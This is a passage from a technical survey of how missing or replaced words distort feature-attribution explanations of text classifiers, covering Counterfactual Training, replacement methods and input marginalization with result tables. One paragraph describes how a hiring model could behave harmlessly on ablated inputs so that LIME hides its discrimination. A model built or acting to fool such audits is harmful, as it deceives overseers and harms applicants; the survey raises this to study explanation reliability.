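| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| decent | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| dreadful | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

"Decent" counts as positive evidence in one model and negative evidence in the other, although the two models' outputs match for every word in the dictionary. The ranking of the words stays the same because each column subtracts a single number from all its scores. In a full sentence, masking different words produces different inputs, so the ranking can change too.

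The size of this effect in practice is less clear. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) finds that text classifiers that differ only in their initial weights give different rankings of words even when their predictions match. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that a new initialisation has a limited effect on the scores, though a larger one for long sentences. Neither finding isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because two models can also reach the same prediction in different ways, in which case their explanations should differ.

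### Training the model on ablated text

If the problem is that the model has learned nothing about ablated text (text with some tokens removed or replaced), the obvious solution is to include such text in its training. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training. For each training example, they

1. choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens,
2. choose at random which tokens to keep,
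3. replace the rest with the method that the explanations will use, and
4. add this copy to the training batch with the original label.

Each training batch contains the full texts and an equal number of ablated copies. The tokens to ablate are chosen at random because computing a real explanation for every training example would take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model.

The labels in step 4 can look wrong. For example, a copy of "not a bad film" might keep only "bad" and still have the label "positive". But the training data will contain many more reviews where "bad" remains and the label is "negative", so the model learns roughly how often texts with the remaining words have each label. Its output for an ablated text then has a basis in the data, unlike its output for the lone mask token.

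To test the effect, Hase and colleagues removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from SNLI examples and measured how often BERT still gave the right label. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Counterfactual Training improved accuracy on the altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods, which are considerable in ordinary models.

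This is a larger benefit than Jain and colleagues found for image transformers. When they removed parts of an image by dropping the corresponding tokens, retraining made almost no difference, and they concluded that it was unnecessary. Their conclusion doesn't seem to apply to text.

The next table compares ordinary training with Counterfactual Training. The accuracies are for unaltered texts and come from the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*. The other columns are LIME's scores in percentage points.

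| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 85.8 → 85.1 | 20.0 → 27.1 | 82.2 → 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 → 73.8 | 2.2 → −1.6 | 52.0 → 36.3 |
| FEVER | 89.7 → 89.7 | −0.2 → 0.4 | 33.9 → 22.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 → 57.4 | −16.1 → −14.9 | 47.6 → 34.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 2.0 → 5.9 | 52.4 → 45.8 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 → 67.8 | −5.2 → −5.9 | 39.8 → 28.6 |

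Accuracy fell slightly, by 0.7 points on average, and it fell on five of the six datasets. Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, by 7 to 16 points. Sufficiency changed little on most datasets but got clearly worse on SNLI.

The change on SNLI is even larger for a simple search that tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best set. Its sufficiency went from −1.5 to 15.4. The negative score means that the ordinary model was more confident with a few selected tokens than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make good scores too easy to get, because it is easier to find tokens that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They conclude that nobody should prefer an ordinary model just because it seems easier to explain.

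This is plausible, but comprehensiveness may also have fallen because Counterfactual Training makes a model better at predicting from whatever words are left, so removing the important ones does less damage. The scores would then fall even if the ordinary model's outputs for ablated text had been meaningful. A more direct test would check whether models trained with different seeds give more similar explanations after Counterfactual Training. The confidence intervals for LIME's comprehensiveness did become narrower on all six datasets, as we would expect if the argument about seeds is right. But the intervals also reflect variation between test examples, so this is only weak evidence.

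Counterfactual Training, unlike ROAR, lets the developer deploy the model trained on ablated text, so the explanations describe the model in use. The developer can also score the explanation of a single prediction, whereas ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach with masked fine-tuning, or training on masked texts while adapting a language model to a task. It adds a statistical check that each masked text is in-distribution for the model, to verify that the training worked.

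None of this helps someone who needs to explain an existing model and can't retrain it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and correct its outputs. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives the classes for an ablated input, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b

They fit the numbers in W and b so that the corrected scores predict the class the model chose for the full input. With four classes, this takes only 20 numbers. Since the distortion varies with the share of the input that is missing, they recommend a separate correction for each share. They tested the correction on medical images, tables of patient data and exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. They report that it often reduces the distortion at least as well as retraining.

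Sridhar and colleagues, though, use "distortion" to mean a change in how often the model predicts each class, and a model can predict every class at the right rate and still give wrong answers. The correction also uses only the final scores. If a word left in the input had no effect on those scores because the input was strange, no choice of W and b can recover the word's effect.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

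*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), which predates BERT, provides some of the best-known evidence that models behave oddly on altered text. It introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text and recomputes the importance of the remaining words, for as long as the prediction stays the same. One might expect the surviving words to matter most.

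In one example, a model is given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortens the question to the word "did", and the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, Feng and colleagues could reduce questions about paragraphs to 2.3 words and SNLI sentences to 1.5. When people answered the reduced questions instead of the full ones, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

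Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. They train the model to be as uncertain as possible about reduced inputs, which is almost the opposite of Counterfactual Training, where reduced inputs keep the original label. After this training, accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Feng and colleagues want the model to be unsure whenever a person would be, whereas Counterfactual Training rewards a good guess from weak evidence, so the model can stay confident about a lone word if that word happens to predict the label in the dataset.

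One of their results also counts against the idea that outputs for strange inputs are mostly accidents of initialisation. They used one model to reduce SNLI inputs, then gave the reduced inputs to a second model with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The two models had different initial weights and settings but the same training data, so the data must have strongly influenced their answers. A lone real word is less strange, though, than a mask token that never appears in the training data.

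The models in these experiments were small recurrent networks, so their failures may not be a good guide to current models. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tests eight newer models on progressively compressed text. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy at the second level of compression fell from 82.4% to 46.9% on school mathematics problems but rose from 79.4% to 83.2% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Compression tries to keep the meaning and input reduction doesn't, so this isn't a repeat of the earlier experiment, but it suggests that the effect of missing words depends heavily on the task. Filler can also matter, as *Prompt Minimization* (2026) cites evidence that large numbers of blank or masked tokens lower language models' accuracy even when the tokens contain nothing distracting.

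### Odd behaviour is still behaviour

A person debugging a model may want to know what it does with strange inputs, because users send half-finished questions and software cuts off documents in the wrong place. If a model answers the one-word question "did" with a confidence of 0.91, its confidence is poor evidence that it has understood the question. Training the model on ablated text first could remove the fault that the debugger was looking for.

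Feng and colleagues give an example where the odd result is also informative about normal inputs. A paragraph states where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised for the Super Bowl, and the question is where the Broncos practised. With "Broncos" deleted, the question no longer identifies a team, but the model still gives the Broncos' location with almost unchanged confidence, so leave-one-out gives the word a low score. Feng and colleagues argue that this score correctly reflects a flaw in the model, which makes too little use of the one word that distinguishes the two teams.

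So the objection to unfamiliar inputs is really an objection to a particular conclusion. The difference f(x) − f(x with "bad" masked) is always a fact about the model. To conclude that the model learned to treat "bad" as evidence, we also need some reason to think that its output for the masked text reflects something it learned. There is such a reason if it trained on masked text, or if several seeds give similar attributions. Otherwise the number may mostly describe how the model reacts to masks. (The same disagreement recurs over the unrealistic inputs that Shapley values often require.)

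Sridhar and colleagues note that someone could exploit a model's behaviour on ablated inputs to conceal its use of race or gender. For example, a hiring model might reject women whenever it receives a complete application, but follow a harmless rule whenever words are missing. If LIME runs the model almost entirely on applications with missing words, its attributions will accurately describe the harmless rule, which the model never applies to a real applicant.

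## Which replacement disturbs the model least?

People who can't retrain a model have to pick a replacement method that it already handles reasonably well. The best method seems to depend heavily on the model. Mask tokens were one of the two best options for BERT in the best-known comparison, but one of the two worst for a small autoregressive model three years later.

### Five methods in BERT and RoBERTa

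Hase and colleagues compared replacement methods using BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer. They used two datasets, SNLI and SST-2, the second of which contains short texts from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each model and dataset, they fine-tuned ten copies with different random seeds on 10,000 unaltered examples. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, as in their test of Counterfactual Training.

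Four of the methods were attention masking, mask tokens, deletion and zero vectors. The fifth, marginalising, fills the gaps several times with generated words and combines the classifier's predictions for the resulting texts. For "not a … film", a second copy of BERT that hasn't been fine-tuned might suggest "bad", "great" and "horror", and the final prediction would combine the classifier's outputs for all three versions.

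Attention masking and mask tokens did best. The table shows the largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy, that the better of these two had over the third-best method.

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same dataset. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or mask tokens for any model that hasn't been trained on ablated text.

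The poor result for zero vectors makes sense, because a BERT-style model never receives a position without a word during training. The result for marginalising is stranger. In principle,

Σ p(label | filled text) × p(filled text | remaining words) = p(label | remaining words)

where the sum runs over all ways to fill the gaps. The right-hand side is the best prediction anyone could make from the remaining words. With a perfect classifier and a perfect generator of fillings, marginalising should therefore come first.

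The generator was not perfect. BERT was originally trained with only about 15% of the tokens hidden, but here it had to restore as much as 80% of a text. It was also trained on general text, so it could easily turn "the … was …" into a sentence about a house. More fillings per text probably wouldn't have helped. Hase and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 on part of the SNLI data, and 10 did slightly better than the rest.

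But the comparison was also uneven. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and used the majority prediction. Marginalising was so slow that they used only one set. Suppose a classifier gives the right label for 70% of the sets that could be removed from a particular review. It is right 70% of the time with one set and about 90% of the time with a majority vote over ten, counting a tie as half right, so voting alone adds about 20 points. Voting lowers accuracy on reviews where the classifier is usually wrong, so the net benefit over a whole dataset would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of the other four methods.

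### Is accuracy a fair measure of unfamiliarity?

Hase and colleagues describe accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the altered texts are. They removed the same tokens with each method, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to the replacement. That attribution is right, but a replacement can also change accuracy by adding evidence or leaving some of the original evidence in place, even when the altered text is familiar to the model.

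Generated words can add evidence. If the generator turns "a dull film" into "a great film", the classifier should predict "positive". The experiment counts this as an error because the original label was "negative", even though the new sentence is normal and the classifier classified it correctly. Such errors may account for some of the accuracy lost by marginalising.

Mask tokens and attention masking preserve the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words, which can help a model predict the label. Suppose that longer second sentences in SNLI more often have the label "neutral". A model could then use the number of mask tokens to guess the label, but it couldn't do this if the tokens were deleted. Accuracy would be lower after deletion because deletion removes more information than masking, even if the shortened text were just as familiar to the model as the masked text.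 This is a smaller version of the problem that Hooker and colleagues raised, of distinguishing the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

A replacement can also disturb the model without changing its accuracy. If it lowers the probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction is still correct, but the leave-one-out attribution is 0.35. Comparing the ten copies' outputs for the same altered text would show the influence of the random seed more directly.

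Two other measures avoid the original labels altogether. The formula for the distortion that Sridhar and colleagues try to correct is

D = Σ q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of original texts that the model puts in class c, q(c) is the share of altered texts, and the sum runs over the classes. If a model divides the original reviews evenly between positive and negative but calls 80% of the altered ones negative, D is 0.19. If the shares stay the same, D is zero.

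The statistical check in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* first records how each number in RoBERTa's internal vectors varies across a set of validation texts. For a new text, it calculates a p-value for how unusual each number is compared with that record, then combines the p-values into one. A very low combined value is evidence that the text is unfamiliar to the model, but a high value can't prove that it is familiar.

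The test doesn't use labels, so a change of label can't count as strangeness. But the validation texts are themselves randomly masked, so the test checks whether the texts masked by an explanation resemble randomly masked texts, not whether they resemble ordinary writing. An input can also have unusual internal vectors without much effect on the output.

### Likelihood in an autoregressive model

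An autoregressive model's own predictions provide another measure. The negative log-likelihood of a text is

NLL = −Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

and it is high when the model finds the text improbable. Perplexity, a common alternative, is the exponential of the average per token.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used this measure on two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one on the classification task. The other was the instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained to follow requests in general, and they used it without further training.

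For each version, they computed the NLL of 200 original texts and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, which about 1% of ordinary texts exceed. They then used an attribution method to rank the tokens by importance, replaced the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and counted how many altered texts exceeded the threshold. Besides the usual replacements, they tried text from an editor, a separate language model they had trained to fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label. The three editors they used had between 1.4 and 6 billion parameters.

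The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts beyond the threshold. Each range covers three attribution methods: the size of the gradient, leave-one-out with zero vectors, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates scores from random samples.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma (%) | Instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
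| Attention masking | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Text from an editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the order is nearly the reverse of BERT's. Mask tokens do far worse than deletion under some attribution methods and somewhat worse under the others. The results are similar on AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, where 86% to 98% of texts fall beyond the threshold with mask tokens, 12% to 75% with deletion and 5% to 8% with the editors.

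The share for deletion varies widely. On SST-2, it was 19.9% when gradient size determined which tokens to delete and 81.4% when KernelSHAP did, so which words are removed can matter as much as what replaces them. One possible reason is that some attribution methods tend to pick neighbouring tokens, and deleting five words in a row leaves only one break in the text, while deleting five scattered words leaves up to five.

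Random deletions, like those in the BERT experiment, would probably be near the upper end of the range. KernelSHAP's choices were hardly better than random when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested how easily an editor could flip the model's prediction.

### How much do these percentages show?

The very high shares for mask and unknown tokens show that the model didn't expect these symbols, but not how much they disturb its answer. Suppose a review has 20 tokens that each contribute 4 to the NLL, for a total of 80 (all numbers here are invented). If we replace two of them with a symbol that the model considers almost impossible, so that each contributes 20, the total rises to 112 even if the other 18 tokens are as probable as before. A symbol that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text will therefore push most texts over the threshold.

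Attention masking has a different problem. It leaves the text alone, so a higher NLL means that the model is worse at predicting the original words when part of the context is blocked. Even a model that handled blocked positions perfectly would do worse, because "film", for example, is harder to predict after "not a" than after "not a bad". The figures of 63% to 81% therefore partly measure lost information, as accuracy does.

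Deletion and editor text are easier to compare, because both give the model a sequence of ordinary tokens. The large difference between them is probably real, though the editors had an advantage because they had learned to write texts like those in the dataset, and the threshold was based on those texts.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides some independent support for using likelihood in this way. It uses perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar a statement is, and checks the idea with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Its main findings also held when average counts of short word sequences replaced perplexity.

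Likelihood can be a very poor measure of how natural a text is when the text is very strange. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that perplexity didn't match the coherence of altered outputs, probably because repetition is easy to predict. After the same token has appeared 20 times, a model assigns a high probability to seeing it again. A long row of mask tokens could therefore get a better score than a short one, even though it is no more natural.

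### Why the order depends on the model and its fine-tuning

For the fine-tuned Gemma, nearly every altered text was within the threshold, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier research that found fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style, because it erodes the model's general knowledge of language. They conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to corrupted inputs.

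The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If fine-tuning has made the model worse at predicting ordinary reviews, the NLL of those reviews goes up, which raises the threshold, and almost no text will exceed it. The results for mask tokens suggest that this happened. About 1% of the original reviews should exceed the threshold, but for two of the three attribution methods, none of the masked reviews did, even though up to half of their tokens were masked.

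The fine-tuned model may still classify altered texts well, because it has learned to rely on words like "dull" and "superb", and most of the surrounding words may have little effect on its predictions. We can't determine this from its likelihoods, so we would need to look at its classifications, as Hase and colleagues did.

How much a replacement disturbs a model also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Even BERT wasn't trained on inputs with 80% of the tokens masked. Fine-tuning on complete texts can make this problem worse. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* warns that the model will probably forget much of what it learned about the mask token. The mask token's good result in BERT and RoBERTa therefore may not hold for every fine-tuned copy.

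An autoregressive model such as Gemma was not trained on mask tokens, so a mask token is little more than an arbitrary symbol to it. Deletion introduces no new symbols. The remaining words may be in an odd order, but the model has a learned embedding for each of them, and its training text probably contained many headlines, notes and broken sentences.

This would explain why the order reverses, but the two studies differ in other ways. One measured accuracy after removing random tokens, while the other measured likelihood after removing tokens chosen by an attribution method. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same models, so we don't know how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the measures.

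### Newer comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how unfamiliar all the standard replacements are to a current large language model. The closest studies use models with at most 8 billion parameters and measure something slightly different.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) examine whether the replacement method changes how well an explanation scores. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the model's original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should get about 50%.

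For GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 examples, an explanation based on attention weights had the following win rates.

| Replacement | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | 59.8 |
| Padding token | 13.4 |
| Unknown token | 12.9 |

Basu and Chakraborty say that the two special tokens produce degenerate outputs in autoregressive models, and they leave these tokens out of their main results. But pure noise would give a win rate near 50%, so the special tokens must have a more systematic effect. The output may become almost the same whichever words remain. Their formula counts ties as losses, so exact ties would push the win rate towards zero. Whatever the cause, this is a second sign, from a different measure and model, that special tokens work poorly in autoregressive models.

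For all seven of their models, they compared deleting words with replacing them with random words from other texts in the dataset, after excluding words that indicate the label. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive" with deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" with random words. The table shows some of the win rates for explanations based on attention weights. e-SNLI is a version of the SNLI dataset with human explanations.

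| Model and dataset | Deletion (%) | Random words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 on IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |

The gap of 44 points in the first row is the largest they found. On short texts the median gap was only 1.7 points, and deletion had the higher win rate in about two thirds of cases. On the long IMDB reviews, most models had higher win rates with random words. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while random words preserve its length. They may be right, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the altered text is more like the model's training data. We don't know how good the explanations are, so either win rate could be misleading.

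Sridhar and colleagues come closer to measuring the disturbance itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B medical exam questions with some words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS", deleted, or hidden by attention masking. They measured the shift in predicted classes with the formula for D above. Across their images, texts and tables, switching replacements didn't reliably reduce the shift.

Even after Llama was fine-tuned on ablated questions, D was still 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other. These values are not much lower than D in the invented example where a model goes from calling half of the reviews negative to calling 80% negative. Training on ablated text may therefore help Llama less than it helped BERT, though accuracy and D are too different for a firm comparison.

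Because there is so little evidence, researchers who explain large models have not settled on one replacement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses padding tokens, both for leave-one-out and as the starting point of Integrated Gradients. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking, because deletion would move the other tokens and require splitting the text into tokens again. *Noiser* (2025) adds small, limited amounts of noise to token embeddings instead of replacing tokens, on the grounds that even minor substitutions can produce out-of-distribution inputs.

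*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces words with "[REDACTED]" to preserve the sentence's grammar. "[REDACTED]" probably appears many times in an autoregressive model's training data, which gives it an advantage over a mask token. But it will have appeared in court filings and government documents, so the replacement may suggest that the missing word was secret or sensitive.

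*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token for each of its language models and states that this removes a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. The Gemma results give good reason to doubt that this holds for autoregressive models in general. Likelihood may exaggerate the problem, but more than 93% of masked texts are beyond the threshold, so studies should show that masked text is in-distribution for each model they use.

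Results are also hard to compare across papers that use different replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its evaluation scores depend on whether it masks or replaces tokens, and advises comparing methods only when the input is altered in the same way.

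## Do fluent replacements give better explanations?

Several explanation methods use a language model to replace removed words with ones that fit the rest of the sentence, on the theory that a classifier's response to fluent text better shows what it has learned. In the most thorough test of this theory, fluent replacements gave no benefit when one word changed at a time and a modest benefit when many words changed together.

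### How input marginalization works

Two groups proposed almost the same method in 2020. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, gave it the name in their title, while Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, called their version OLM. It is a one-word version of the marginalising that Hase and colleagues tested. To compute the attribution of token i, the method

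1. replaces the token with a mask token and runs BERT, which gives each word w in its vocabulary a probability q(w) of filling the gap,
2. puts each word in the gap in turn and runs the classifier on the result,
3. averages the classifier's outputs, with q(w) as the weights, and
4. compares this average with the output for the original text.

The average is

m = Σ q(w) × f(x with w in place of token i)

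Only BERT receives the mask token, so the classifier never has to process one. For example, BERT might propose three words to fill the gap in "not a … film".

| Word in the gap | Probability from BERT | Output of the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bad | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| great | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| horror | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The weighted average is 0.555. Harbecke and Alt use the difference in probability, f(x) − m, so "bad" gets 0.345. Kim and colleagues use the difference in log-odds,

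log₂( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) − log₂( m / (1 − m) )

which is 2.85 here. The two scores always have the same sign, but the log-odds score can become very large when the classifier is almost certain. Note that the original word, "bad", is one of the words in the average.

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so an exact average would need that many classifier runs for every token. Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001, which leaves an average of 791 words per token. The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with the exact ones. Harbecke and Alt instead draw 100 words per token from BERT's distribution.

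### What was the evidence for it?

Kim and colleagues begin with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important. They attribute the drop to how strange the altered text is. Harbecke and Alt describe a classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Removing almost any word from a positive review would then lower the output, while removing words from a negative review would change nothing, so the attributions would reflect grammar rather than sentiment.

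Kim and colleagues scored their method, input marginalization, by replacing the words of a review with words drawn from BERT, starting with the highest attribution. They stopped at 20% of the words and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A smaller area is better because it means the output fell quickly. Input marginalization scored 0.497 on 700 film reviews, against 0.517 for leave-one-out with the unknown token and 0.528 with padding.

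They also used people's sentiment tags for single words in SST-2. With input marginalization, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 72% of the words tagged positive, compared with 64% with padding. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 with padding. But the tags record what words mean to people, and a classifier may well rely on neutral words. Many neutral words are also easy to guess from context, and input marginalization gives such words low scores for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

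Kim and colleagues didn't compare their method with plain deletion. They also didn't compare it with using the mask token, because their classifiers' training data for the task didn't contain it.

Harbecke and Alt showed that OLM's explanations differ from those of leave-one-out with deletion, but they didn't try to show that OLM's were better, noting that there is no general way to evaluate explanations. The correlation between the two methods was 0.60 on pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, 0.52 on film reviews, and only 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

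One of Harbecke and Alt's examples shows where such differences come from. RoBERTa correctly classified "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Their method was the only one they compared that gave "forced" a high score. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm", which reduced the probability of "negative" to 0.0007, and "cold", which left it at about 1. The score therefore depends heavily on how often the replacements are words like "warm", which add evidence of their own. An average hides this variation, so they also report the standard deviation of the outputs.

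### The deletion test favours deletion, and the BERT test favours BERT

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and added plain deletion to the comparison. They also ran the test in two ways, once deleting the highest-scoring words and once replacing each with the language model's top suggestion. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

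| Dataset and source of replacement words | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token | Plain deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, BERT | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, BERT | Replaces them | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Replaces them | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
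| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletes them | 0.498 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.442 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Replaces them | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.500 |

Input marginalization ranks first in every test that replaces words and last in every test that deletes them, where plain deletion ranks first.

Plain deletion wins when the test also deletes words, because it ranks words by how much the output falls when each is deleted. The first word it removes is the one whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it on that step. Another method could do better on later steps, because words have combined effects.

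Input marginalization's advantage in the BERT test is less obvious. On film reviews, BERT's top suggestion is the original word about half the time. Replacing a word with itself changes nothing, so a method does badly in this test if it ranks such words highly. Input marginalization gives them low scores because it uses the same suggestions.

Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias, because they also remove words in a particular way. The table shows that Kim and colleagues' test couldn't have determined which method is more faithful, and that a fair test has to remove words in a way that favours none of the methods. The table doesn't show which method is more faithful either.

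### Retraining, human highlights and random weights

Pham and colleagues then compared input marginalization with plain deletion on SST-2 using ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. They also ran a version of the test in which BERT replaced the highest-scoring words. The table shows the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers, where lower accuracy is better.

| How the test removes words | Share removed | Input marginalization (%) | Plain deletion (%) | Random words (%) |
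| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes them | 10% | 76.2 | 74.6 | 89.2 |
| Deletes them | 20% | 70.1 | 68.9 | 87.8 |
| Deletes them | 30% | 66.5 | 67.9 | 85.6 |
| Replaces them | 10% | 77.4 | 76.8 | 89.4 |
| Replaces them | 20% | 71.6 | 72.0 | 88.2 |
| Replaces them | 30% | 67.7 | 67.6 | 85.2 |

Both methods find far more informative words than random selection does, but their results are similar. The only statistically significant difference, in the first row, favours plain deletion (p = 0.037), and one such result in six comparisons could easily be due to chance. ROAR also has the problems described earlier.

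Input marginalization and plain deletion differed more clearly in how well they agreed with human highlights. On film reviews, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.52 for input marginalization and 0.53 for deletion. On e-SNLI, counting only the words that three annotators had marked, the scores were 0.46 for input marginalization and 0.52 for deletion. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, they were 0.09 and 0.23, and input marginalization found only 6% of the highlighted tokens. However, agreement with people is weak evidence of faithfulness.

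The last comparison replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers, which should change an explanation of the classifier a great deal. On SST-2, the scores of 71% of the tokens changed sign with plain deletion, compared with 62% with input marginalization. The scores changed by an average of 0.46 with deletion and 0.31 with marginalization.

Pham and colleagues tested a shortcut version of input marginalization, which averages over BERT's ten most likely words. It did about as well as the full version in the deletion test (0.473 against 0.478), but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.72. Small differences, like the one in the film review highlights, might therefore disappear with the full version. The large gap on MultiRC would probably remain, because it has a simple mathematical explanation.

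### Why predictable words score close to zero

Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word. Since the original word is part of the average, we can write

m = p × f(x) + Σ q(w) × f(x with w)

where the sum now covers only the other words. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p. Subtracting m from f(x) gives

f(x) − m = Σ q(w) × ( f(x) − f(x with w) )

Each output is between 0 and 1, so no difference in the brackets can be larger than 1 in either direction. The whole sum therefore can't be larger than the sum of its weights:

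|f(x) − m| ≤ 1 − p

Pham and colleagues illustrate this with a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793, so the word's attribution is at most 0.0207 for any classifier, even one that outputs 1 when "stepping" is present and 0 when it isn't.

Input marginalization also underrates words that predict each other. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives the three words probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9877 and 0.9628, so all three get scores near zero even if the phrase decides the classification. Plain deletion underrates these words only if the classifier's prediction barely changes when one is removed, but input marginalization does so whenever BERT can guess the removed word.

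Such words are common. BERT's top prediction matched the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, where examples average about 300 tokens and provide much more context. When the prediction matched, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86. The limit for these words is therefore typically between 0.14 and 0.19, and much lower for many of them.

A better language model would make the problem worse, because it would guess more words correctly. Kim and colleagues expected the opposite. When they fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the score of "film" in their examples fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321, which they took as a sign of more accurate explanations. But the classifier hadn't changed, and the fine-tuned BERT may just have got better at guessing that a film review contains the word "film".

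The limit of 1 − p applies to differences in probability, but Kim and colleagues report log-odds. The largest possible positive scores for "stepping" are as follows.

| Original output f(x) | Largest difference in probability | Largest difference in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.019 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.021 | 4.47 |

So Pham and colleagues go too far when they say that predictable words always get scores near zero. If a classifier is almost certain, a small drop in probability is a large drop in log-odds. Predictability still greatly lowers the maximum score. With an original output of 0.999, a word that BERT considers only 1% likely could score up to 16.6.

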